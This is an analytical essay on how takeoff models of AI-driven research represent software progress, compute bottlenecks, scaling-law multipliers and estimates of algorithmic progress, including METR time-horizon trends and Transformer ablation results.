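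Models that agree on r can still disagree about how fast progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, which gives an r of about 1.4, not far above Forethought's 1.2. But Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 24% less time than the one before, and that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The difference in speed comes mainly from λ. Their average λ is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply output by 2.6, as though researchers helped one another more than they duplicated work. Forethought's corresponding figure, after allowing for duplication and compute, is 0.3. Chan and colleagues leave out compute limits, and the speed they calculate depends heavily on a value of λ that Jones's model would normally rule out.

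Historical estimates of r may also be too high, because compute grew throughout the period studied and some advances, such as the Transformer, bring large gains only at large scale. An estimate that credits the whole gain to software will therefore overstate what AI researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. It will also average routine improvements with a new architecture, so a single r shows little about how often large changes occur or how much each contributes.

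### Where the equations assume continuity

In Forethought's simulation, software advances one doubling at a time and r falls in equal steps, so neither can jump. This rules out both a new paradigm and an early stall, and Forethought therefore expects the model to understate the chances of very fast and very slow outcomes.

The simulation also represents AI ability by a single number. More copies, faster thinking and better judgement all count as more software, and the equation converts each into an equivalent number of parallel researchers. Ho and Whitfill criticize this approach because infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little. If a new design could solve research problems that no number of older systems could, it would not be equivalent to any finite number of their copies. The equation can therefore represent a new-capability shift only as an infinite increase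 in software.

The simulation also assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities by as much as in recent years. Forethought thinks this might be too optimistic, because developers may have to use a lot of compute to generate high-quality data. It might also be too pessimistic if researchers find architectures that scale better. Finding such an architecture would be a slope shift, and the simulation has no parameter for it.

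A subtler problem is that β makes ideas harder to find as the level of software rises, regardless of what caused the rise. Suppose AI researchers discover a design that makes software 100 times better overnight, in the model's units. With p = 0.3, the larger effective workforce would make research about four times faster. But with β = 0.25, ideas would also become about three times harder to find, as if researchers had used up all the easy improvements along the way. Overall, research would speed up by only 26%. That might be right for a long series of small improvements, but a new design could open up many easy improvements, and the speed-up would then be closer to fourfold. To represent this, a modeller would have to reset the difficulty of research as well as raise the level of software.

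Forethought's main conclusion is that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be three times faster than now and might be ten times faster, but would not be 30 times faster without a major paradigm shift. The 30-times claim follows almost directly from an input to the simulation. The highest ceiling is 16 years of progress away, so no run can fit 30 years of progress into one, whatever the value of r. Forethought recognises that reaching that speed within its framework would need 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, and considers a paradigm shift the more likely route. The simulation therefore gives no independent evidence about how fast progress could be after such a shift.

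AI systems that do research may also be better at some kinds of improvement than others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where results are easy to check, as when engineers make a trained model cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures. They show that this could produce a "growth spurt". If training depends on two processes and AI improves only one, overall progress stalls once the other accounts for most of the training cost. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. If AI systems worked mainly on such tasks, progress could accelerate for a while without bringing a successor to deep learning much closer.

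### Could compute stop the loop?

Sceptics of the software intelligence explosion mostly accept the feedback loop but doubt that it can go far without more hardware. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They say a runaway loop would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but researchers also need results from experiments, which require compute. Of the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, both three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* rejects a software-only explosion for similar reasons and also cites a shortage of real-world data.

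The dispute depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Extra labour can make up for a lack of compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute eventually limits progress, however much labour there is. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argue that an elasticity this low would stop the loop before software became ten times more efficient. In the standard formula, if labour and compute start out equally important, an elasticity of 0.7 means that unlimited labour could raise research effort only about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett admit that evidence from manufacturing is weak and that AI research could be an exception. Forethought's formula assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so compute slows the loop but never imposes a hard limit.

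Defenders of the loop reply that AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, make fewer mistakes and learn more from small tests. They also point out that compute for experiments has grown by many orders of magnitude since the early 2010s, far more than the number of researchers. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, labour should have become the bottleneck, and companies should now be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. This is a good argument against total compute being the bottleneck, but a weaker one against the bottleneck being the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown too, so companies may not be able to afford many more such experiments than before.

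*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity for both kinds of limit. It uses 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to measure how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. With compute itself as the input, the estimated elasticity is 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for compute. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, it is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

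The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each company, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute. This implies that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, though the second calculation uses that number as an input. The ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Calculating compute prices differently lowers even the more favourable result from 2.58 to 0.89.

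A milder bottleneck could still stop acceleration. Ho and Whitfill keep the elasticity at 1 but estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort. On fixed hardware, only the remaining third can grow, so they divide their estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter at the corresponding step. They argue that the most important experiments are close to frontier size, and that growing compute budgets had not increased the number of these experiments. If they had divided by three, their final estimate would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2, and progress would have slowed from the start.

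Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what works at large scale, and a new paradigm could change this. If a design's advantage appeared only in very large training runs, even millions of AI researchers would have difficulty discovering it on fixed hardware. A design that learned quickly from little data might take little compute to test, and would ease the bottleneck for later research. None of these estimates can account for either case, because they all use data from a period in which developers were scaling up deep learning.

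Ho and Whitfill have a broader objection to Jones's equation. He wrote it for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, but modellers now apply it to research workforces that might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that an infinite number of researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, although some experiments take months and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill recommend testing the assumptions directly, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

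Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's current strength. In their estimate, multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is about 1, the loop can sustain its own acceleration once each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents arrived, though this gain has been rising. The 15% threshold comes from scaling laws, which measure the effect of more compute rather than better software, so it may be wrong if the gains from software depend on scale.

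## What happens to a compute multiplier when scaling behaviour changes

Davidson's model and Forethought's both multiply compute by a single number that represents software quality. Modellers can use scaling laws to check when this is legitimate. If they know how loss falls with compute for an old design and a new one, they can use school algebra to derive the multiplier between the two and the conditions under which it stays constant, grows or stops existing.

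### Two curves and the ratio between them

Suppose developers train both designs on the same data. Leave aside for now the part of the loss that no design can remove. What remains is

old design: A × C^(−a)

new design: B × C^(−b)

The constants A and B set the height of each curve, and the exponents a and b set how fast it falls as compute C grows. Now let X be the compute the old design would need to match what the new one achieves with C:

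A × X^(−a) = B × C^(−b)

Rearranging gives X^a = (A/B) × C^b, and taking the a-th root gives

X = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a)

The multiplier is X divided by C:

multiplier = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so the multiplier is constant, as in a level shift. The multiplier is much larger when the curves are flatter, because the old design then needs far more compute to make up the same difference in loss. For example, a design that lowers the reducible loss by 10% at every scale has a multiplier of 2.9 if a = 0.1 and 8.2 if a = 0.05.

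If b is larger than a, the multiplier grows with compute, which is a slope shift. With b/a = 1.2, five more orders of magnitude of compute raise the multiplier by a factor of 10^(5 × 0.2), or ten. This factor is sensitive to the ratio, and with b/a = 1.4 it would be 100.

| b/a | Growth of the multiplier over five OOMs of compute |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.8× |
| 1.2 | 10× |
| 1.4 | 100× |
| 2 | 100,000× |
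| 10 | 10⁴⁵× |

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) derives the multiplier in the same way, and its results belong near the top of the table. The best design in the paper is a Transformer that gains extra layers partway through training. Its fitted advantage over a standard Transformer is 1.6× at 10²⁰ FLOP and a projected 2.7× at 10²⁵, which implies a b/a of about 1.05. This slope shift is small enough that a takeoff model could ignore it without much harm. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured for LSTMs and Transformers have a ratio of about 1.4, which is too large for any model covering many OOMs to ignore.

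Two curves with different slopes must cross somewhere, and below the crossing the design with the steeper curve is worse. With b/a = 1.2, the multiplier two OOMs below the crossing is 0.4, so the old design needs less than half as much compute. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) gives an example with optimizers, the rules by which a training program adjusts a network's numbers. An optimizer called ADANA performs worse than Muon and SOAP in shorter training runs, but gains on both as runs get longer and eventually matches Muon. The comparison varies the length of training instead of total compute, but the algebra is the same.

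The multiplier's growth also depends on whether C is the new design's compute or the old design's. The formula above uses the new design's, but Gundlach et al. and Chen et al. use the old design's, which changes the exponent from b/a − 1 to 1 − a/b. For b/a = 1.2, the same two curves then give 6.8-fold growth over five OOMs instead of tenfold, and both figures are correct.

A multiplier can shrink with scale too. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that the advantage of Muon, SOAP and similar optimizers over AdamW, the usual choice, fell from 1.4× in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× in models with 1.2 billion. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) got a steady 1.4× over a similar range by adjusting the training settings for each size. With a less suitable adjustment, Muon's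 advantage at the largest size dropped below 1.1×. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their modified Transformers with settings tuned for the standard one, its better slope disappeared. An exponent therefore depends on both the design and the training recipe, and bad tuning can create or hide a difference in slope.

### A floor under the old design

Real loss curves flatten out at a floor above zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. If both designs have the same floor, this hardly matters, since the modeller can subtract it from both losses and apply the formula to the rest.

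The result changes if the old design has an additional floor of its own. The program that predicts each word from the previous four has one, because some words depend on text it never sees. Call this extra loss F. The matching condition becomes

F + A × X^(−a) = B × C^(−b)

and the compute the old design needs is

X = [A / (B × C^(−b) − F)]^(1/a)

As the new design's reducible loss falls towards F, the denominator approaches zero and X grows without limit. Once the loss reaches F, there is no solution. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as an edge case in which the multiplier is undefined, or informally infinite, but it is also the mathematical form of a new-capability shift.

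The table gives an invented example in which A = B and a = b = 0.1. Without the extra floor, the two designs would be identical and the multiplier would always be 1.

| Compute used by the new design | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 10 OOMs below the point where it reaches the old floor | 2.9 |
| 5 OOMs below | 45 |
| 3 OOMs below | 1,000 |
| 2 OOMs below | 21,000 |
| 1 OOM below | 7.4 million |
| At that point or beyond | No finite value |

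The multiplier starts growing long before it becomes infinite. Between the first two rows, it grows about 15-fold over five OOMs, as it would in a slope shift with b/a = 1.24. A researcher whose experiments stopped there would probably report a slope shift, and would predict a multiplier of about 700 at the point where the true value is infinite.

The usual way of fitting the curves makes this mistake easier to make. Chen and colleagues estimate the floor from the standard Transformer and apply it to every other design, so their method could not detect a difference in floors. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the floors separately and found a floor of about 1.9 for LSTMs and for both older and newer Transformers. That is some evidence against LSTMs having a different floor, but the largest models in the study had fewer than 30 million parameters, and a slightly higher floor is hard to detect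 while the rest of the loss is still large.

### Old units and new units

The last ratio in the earlier table, b/a = 10, comes from the 2025 exchange about effective compute in the comments on Forethought's paper. In Davidson's reply, one doubling of compute in a new paradigm is worth a thousandfold increase today, which is about ten doublings. Each OOM in the new paradigm is therefore worth about ten in the old. Progress that seemed like "just a couple of OOMs" to people working in the new paradigm would be about 20 OOMs on the old curve. The 30 OOMs that Forethought's model would need for thirty years of progress in one year would be about three OOMs in the new paradigm.

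The reader was right that effective compute, as usually defined, would have risen enormously. Davidson was using the new paradigm's compute as his unit, which is reasonable, but a modeller who changes the unit for one quantity has to change it for the others too.

In the Full Takeoff Model, for example, AI that can perform all tasks requires 4 OOMs more compute, using 2020 methods, than AI that can perform 20% of them. Suppose a developer reaches the 20% mark just as Davidson's hypothetical paradigm arrives, and that the new design starts out no better than the old one. The developer then needs only 0.4 OOMs more compute, a factor of 2.5, to cross the gap. A modeller who switched to OOMs of compute with the new design but left the gap at 4 would make takeoff ten times too long, measured in those OOMs.

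Forethought's upper estimate of the ceiling on software is 16 OOMs above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. If those are OOMs in the old paradigm, the new paradigm would reach the ceiling after 1.6 of its own OOMs. If software could still improve by 16 OOMs within the new paradigm, the ceiling would be 160 old OOMs away. Which is right can't be settled by algebra, because it depends on what limits the new design.

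The choice of units already affects measurements of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers, trained with more compute each year, that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, over which the calculation gives the mixture of experts a constant 2× advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two other studies in which that advantage is larger and rises with scale, so the growth rate relative to ordinary Transformers is probably above zero. Even so, a growth rate for software is hard to interpret unless the modeller names the design it is relative to.

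### Recording a shift and predicting one

With hindsight, a modeller can describe any finite shift as a multiplier. For example, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the Transformer's gain over earlier designs at 7.2×, with a 95% interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. If the scaling slopes differ, a single multiplier can be right at only one scale. A series of multipliers, one for each year's largest training run, would record past gains accurately but would still be a poor basis for forecasting.

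Suppose a design with b/a = 1.2 arrives when its multiplier is 1, and developers then increase compute tenfold a year for five years. The multiplier rises to ten. An analyst who attributes to software any progress that compute doesn't explain will record software growth of 58% a year, although nobody has improved the software since the design appeared. If the supply of chips then stops growing, an analyst who extrapolates this trend will predict another tenfold gain over the next five years, but the design itself will provide none.

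The same mistake can inflate estimates of r for a software feedback loop on fixed hardware. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter adds that, as far as its author knows, no existing model of that loop explicitly counts growth in training compute as a source of software progress. Some include compute for experiments, but that compute helps researchers find better methods, and the growth in this example required no new methods.

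A single software term also gives every developer the same multiplier. But under a slope shift with b/a = 1.2, a developer with 1% of the leader's compute gets a multiplier 2.5 times smaller than the leader's. A model fitted to the leader would therefore overestimate how much a small competitor gains by copying the leader's methods.

A slope shift can also look smooth or abrupt depending on when researchers discover it. If they discover the same design at the scale where the two curves cross, effective compute doesn't jump but grows faster afterwards. If they discover it five OOMs later, effective compute jumps tenfold at once and then grows at the same faster rate. Forethought gives a similar example of an algorithm that is worth 3× today but might be worth 100× if researchers found it after years of growth in compute.

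A modeller can impose any of these histories on a fixed-slope model by hand, but the model cannot generate them. In its equations, research increases the software term, which raises the capability curve without tilting it, so simulated research never changes the exponent. A model that predicted slope shifts would need a rule for when the exponent changes and by how much. Forethought's picture of scale-dependent progress suggests that this rule would be hard to estimate, because growing compute makes new pools of possible algorithms worth exploring, and the next pool may be much richer or poorer than the last. A new-capability shift would be even harder to model, since no finite multiplier exists past its threshold.

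### One score for designs with different strengths

The algebra assumes that a single loss captures how good a design is. This is usually a fair approximation for two versions of the same kind of network trained on the same text, but even then the multiplier depends on the measure used. Chen and colleagues estimate that their design has a multiplier of 1.8 at the compute of their largest run when they compare losses. When they instead compare the compute each design needs to match various GPT-3 models on CORE, a combined score from many language tests, the multiplier is between 2.5 and 3.5.

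Designs that differ more can change places in a ranking. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) describes experiments in which the ranking of architectures changed even under matched training conditions, and it recommends that researchers specify how data, compute and training time vary along the scale they use. A multiplier also depends on the kind of task. A looped Transformer runs its data through the same layers several times, which adds computation steps without adding parameters. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that such a network performs about as well as an ordinary one of the same computational depth on reasoning tasks, but is much worse at memorising facts. Its correct multiplier would therefore be different on a test made up mostly of reasoning problems than on one made up mostly of trivia.

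Suppose a future design has a multiplier of 100 on reasoning and 1/100 on recall. Its average multiplier on a logarithmic scale is 1, so a takeoff model that used this average would show no progress. Yet if AI research depends mainly on reasoning, and the AI can look up the facts it needs, the design could greatly speed up the feedback loop. Forethought avoids part of this problem by defining capability as ability at AI research, which suits a model of that loop. Davidson weights tasks by wages, which suits a model of the economy. The two measures could therefore rate the same design very differently. And if the new design can do a task that the old one could never do, its multiplier on that task is infinite, and so is any average that includes it.

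Loss also leaves out much of what makes AI useful, and Forethought notes that nobody cares about it for its own sake. Training a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful without making its original training more efficient. Researchers also have no agreed public measure of how well a model handles situations unlike those it trained on. Loss doesn't measure running costs either. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to ten times more training compute, but at a substantially higher cost per answer. In a takeoff model, that cost determines how many AI researchers a company can run, so a design with a large training multiplier could still leave the company with a smaller, though more capable, research workforce.

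## Estimates of algorithmic progress from the record of past models

Modellers estimate the software growth rate for a takeoff model from past AI systems. They note how much compute each published system used and how well it performed, then work out how quickly the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. The record contains only the systems developers chose to build, so a new design usually appears in it together with more compute and better data.

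### From image recognition to language

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, became the standard study of the subject and reviews the early estimates. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained well-known image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the best system of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, so efficiency had doubled roughly every 16 months. Cotra relied on this study for Bio Anchors. Two years later, in Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to a hundred vision systems. They reported that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 650-fold over seven years. Hernandez and Brown measured only the compute needed to match AlexNet, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu fitted curves that also covered more accurate systems.

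Ho and colleagues applied the second approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their losses on standard test texts. Leaving out the floor, which the data were too noisy to locate, their equation is

loss = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the number of years since a reference date. The two exponentials represent algorithmic progress. A network released t years after the reference date performs as if it had e^(gt) times as many parameters and had been trained on e^(ht) times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate g + h. The exponents α and β are the same for every model in every year.

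In the best fit, efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending this trend over 2014 to 2023 gives the often quoted gain of 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, because their data contain no gain as large as 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so by this estimate software supplied about four of the ten orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute.

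### What a trend line does to a jump

The equation has a growth rate for software but no way to represent a sudden improvement. If software efficiency jumped a hundredfold in the middle of a ten-year record of evenly spaced models and did not otherwise change, the straight line that best fits the record on a logarithmic scale would rise by 0.3 OOMs a year. An analyst would then report that software efficiency doubles every year.

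| Time | True efficiency | Efficiency on the fitted trend |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.3 |
| Just before the jump | 1 | 10 |
| Just after the jump | 100 | 10 |
| Year 10 | 100 | 320 |
| Year 20, with no new discoveries | 100 | 320,000 |

The line spreads the jump over the whole decade and overstates its size. The forecast is worse, because it assumes ten more years of doubling after the one good idea has had its full effect. A modeller who knew about the jump might instead expect a similar jump about once a decade, at an unpredictable date.

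Ho and colleagues looked for a break in the trend by letting the growth rate change at the start of a chosen year, and tried several years from 2016 to 2020. Estimated progress was much faster after the break when they set it at 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, but only slightly faster when they used the other years. They do not regard this as strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and they warn that their test could easily miss a smaller one.

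They also estimated the Transformer's contribution separately, using data on 103 Transformers and 127 other models. This version of the equation lowers the loss of every Transformer by the same proportion. The best fit is a 4.6% reduction, which gives the 7.2-fold compute multiplier. On a logarithmic scale, that multiplier is about 20% of all the software progress in the period, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. However, the estimate assumes a level shift, because it applies the same proportion at every scale. Hernandez and Brown had found a 61-fold gain when they compared the Transformer with an older design on English-to-French translation.

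A slope shift, in which the curve gradually steepens, would fit the data about as well as steadily rising efficiency. Versions of the equation in which Ho and colleagues let the exponents change over time explained 88% to 91% of the variation in models left out of the fit, against 91% for the preferred version. The two possibilities nevertheless imply very different futures if compute stops growing.

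### Better methods and bigger budgets

The equation also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this is hard to believe, and that developers decide how much to train after seeing how good their methods are. If those with the best methods also use the most data, some of the effect of better methods is attributed to data, and algorithmic progress is underestimated. Progress is overestimated if good methods let developers use less data.

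The error could be large. Ho and colleagues calculate the growth rate of data efficiency by dividing the yearly improvement in loss by β. Their β is about 0.04, while experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. Using the experimental value would cut the growth rate to about a ninth. Some later papers describe this as a tenfold reduction in estimated progress, but that understates the effect, because the correction applies to the growth rate and not to the total gain. If the correction applied to the whole trend, efficiency would double about every six years, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to threefold.

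Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the low β to the scale of the models in their data. The bias could also be in the opposite direction. In Whitfill's simulations, a true growth rate of 45% a year is estimated at 93% if data and unobserved algorithm quality have a correlation of −0.5, but at 16.5% if the correlation is +0.5. Ho has since written for Epoch AI that the objection is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

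A change of paradigm is likely to produce a positive correlation between better algorithms and greater compute. Developers scaled up the Transformer partly because it made good use of large amounts of compute, so the regression may have attributed some of the design's benefit to compute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for the Transformer could be too low for this reason.

A partial remedy is to account for lasting differences between companies. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a study of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 that separates each company's advantage from progress shared across the field. This corrects for companies whose methods are always better than average, but not for a company that gives its largest budget to its best design.

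### Newer estimates and the role of data

Most newer estimates use scores on tests of ability instead of loss, and tend to be higher. A common method is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher does this for many scores and combines the results with weights he chose himself. The compute needed to reach a score falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 30,000-fold on one line fitted to very few models. The weighted average is 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 6-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold a year, depending on the method. Ho's best guess, in the Epoch AI review that collects these figures, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

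Some estimates agree closely. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes cites three for how long the compute requirement takes to halve: 8 months from the regression of Ho and colleagues, 6 months from a guess by Amodei, and 7½ months from the falling prices of open models. Because these estimates were reached in such different ways, they may not measure the same thing.

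All these figures count better data as software progress, and data may account for most of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small language models from scratch, combining seven published model recipes with seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text made training 12 times more efficient. Replacing the 2019 recipe, GPT-2's, with the 2025 one made it 3.7 times more efficient. Replacing both made it about 15 times more efficient over the six years, or 57% a year. This is less than the product of the separate gains, so the two improvements overlap.

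If most software progress comes from choosing better text, a fast trend is poor evidence that new designs arrive often. The trend may also be hard to sustain, because most of these text collections are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering it. However, small experiments probably exaggerate the importance of data, because a small network has less capacity to spare for bad text than a large one. Patel and Han also argue that better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit their experiments could not measure.

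*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds similarly slow growth of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed, based on record times in a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model. Both rates are well below the 3-fold to 10-fold a year found in observational studies. Gundlach and colleagues provide experimental evidence that much of the difference comes from gains that appear only at large scale.

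### Reasoning models as a tenfold gain

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg estimated the effect of reasoning models as a multiplier on training compute. They fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models and used it to find how much compute such a model would need to match o1, the first reasoning model. Dividing this by the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, gave a multiplier of about 9 on a set of difficult science questions. Across several OpenAI and Anthropic models and three tests of science and mathematics, the multiplier ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

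If software improves threefold a year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of progress. Only part of the gain came from training. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, came from letting the model think for longer, which made its output 10 to 20 times as long. Reasoning helped a great deal with competition mathematics but hardly at all with guessing where a photograph was taken.

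Each of these comparisons gives the multiplier at only one scale, so it cannot show whether a change is a level shift or a slope shift. Ho and Berg add that a very large multiplier may describe a training run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text.

### The bend in METR's trend

METR's time horizons provide a longer record, and their growth has sped up. A system's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds half the time. Poleg's *Old/New* gives METR's fitted doubling time as 188 days (3.8-fold growth a year) for the whole record, from 2019 to April 2026, and 129 days (7.1-fold growth a year) for the part since 2023.

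The bend is probably not a measurement error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, and this possible bias remains untested. The newest measurements are also less trustworthy than the older ones, since METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

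Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a formula that helps to compare explanations:

horizon growth = γ × (compute growth + software growth)

The sum in brackets is the logarithmic growth rate of effective compute, and the slope γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in how much compute went into them. At that slope, a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. They conclude that software efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, so software contributed slightly less than physical compute, which grew about fourfold a year.

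With γ at 0.45, effective compute would have to grow 19-fold a year to match the trend over the whole record and 75-fold a year to match the trend since 2023. The table shows how large each possible cause would have to be to explain the difference by itself.

| Possible cause | Change needed |
|---|---|
| More spending on compute | Physical compute grows 16-fold a year instead of 4.1-fold |
| Faster software progress | Software efficiency grows 18-fold a year instead of 4.7-fold |
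| Slope shift | γ rises from 0.45 to 0.66 |
| Level shift | Effective compute jumps about 20-fold once, in mid-2024 |

The jump can be this small because a line fitted through a jump exaggerates it, as in the invented record above. The middle of the later period is August 2024, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model the following month. A tenfold gain at that point would produce about three quarters of the bend. This suggests that reasoning models may explain much of the bend, but Ho and Berg measured the gain on science and mathematics questions, and their range of 1 to 100 is so wide that reasoning models could explain none of the bend or all of it.

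Growth in total training compute looks like the weakest explanation for the faster trend. Ho observes for Epoch AI that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Increased use of compute for reinforcement learning is a better candidate, because the initial amount was so small that developers could multiply it many times over with little effect on their total compute. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the faster trend to this increase, and predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of total compute.

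The later data could in principle distinguish a level shift from a slope shift, because the doubling time should return to its old value after a level shift but stay short after a slope shift for as long as effective compute keeps growing at the same rate. A few years of data are not enough to distinguish them clearly, especially while spending on reinforcement learning is also changing. The estimate of γ doesn't help either, since it comes from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which are ordinary language models from before the change.

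Compute and software are hard to separate even in a smooth trend. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so software growth depends on how fast experimental compute grows. Halving the growth of all compute would halve the growth of time horizons. They use OpenAI's spending projections to forecast that AI will reach a one-month horizon in 2033, four years later than the simple trend implies. They assume that extra researchers, human or AI, cannot make up for a shortage of experiments, and this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion.

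That assumption has become harder to defend, because AI systems now do much of the research. A METR investigation found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR's range for the speed-up is roughly 1.3-fold to 3-fold (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing research, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons from the public version. Software is only one source of progress, so Cotra calculates that compute multipliers must have been growing two to three times as fast as before.

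This kind of speed-up doesn't require a change of paradigm, since more research effort produces faster progress in the existing equations. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning. A modeller would have to represent that part of the acceleration differently, with a higher r or a new capability curve.

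## Experiments that compare old and new designs at several scales

Historically, model designs have changed along with data and budgets. Experimenters can isolate the effect of design by training an old and a new design on the same text at increasing model sizes and checking whether the compute multiplier stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers in a November 2025 paper, to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain reported in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

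### Removing one improvement at a time

Their first experiments used a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 50,000 times smaller than GPT-3. In each test they put back an older component, retuned the learning rate (which sets how much each training step changes the network) and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
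|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| The AdamW optimizer instead of plain SGD | 1.67× |
| "Rotary" codes for word positions instead of "sinusoidal" ones | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17× |
| A simpler rescaling formula | 1.09× |
| A different timetable for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05× |

These gains overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they also built a "retro" Transformer with older versions of four components at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient. They estimated only 1.33 times from the fitted curves and 2.7 times from a comparison of individual training runs. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Modellers who multiply gains from separate papers will therefore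 tend to overestimate progress.

Even including the switch from LSTMs, the total gain at this scale was 7.9×. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers (programs that split text into pieces) raises the total to about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes

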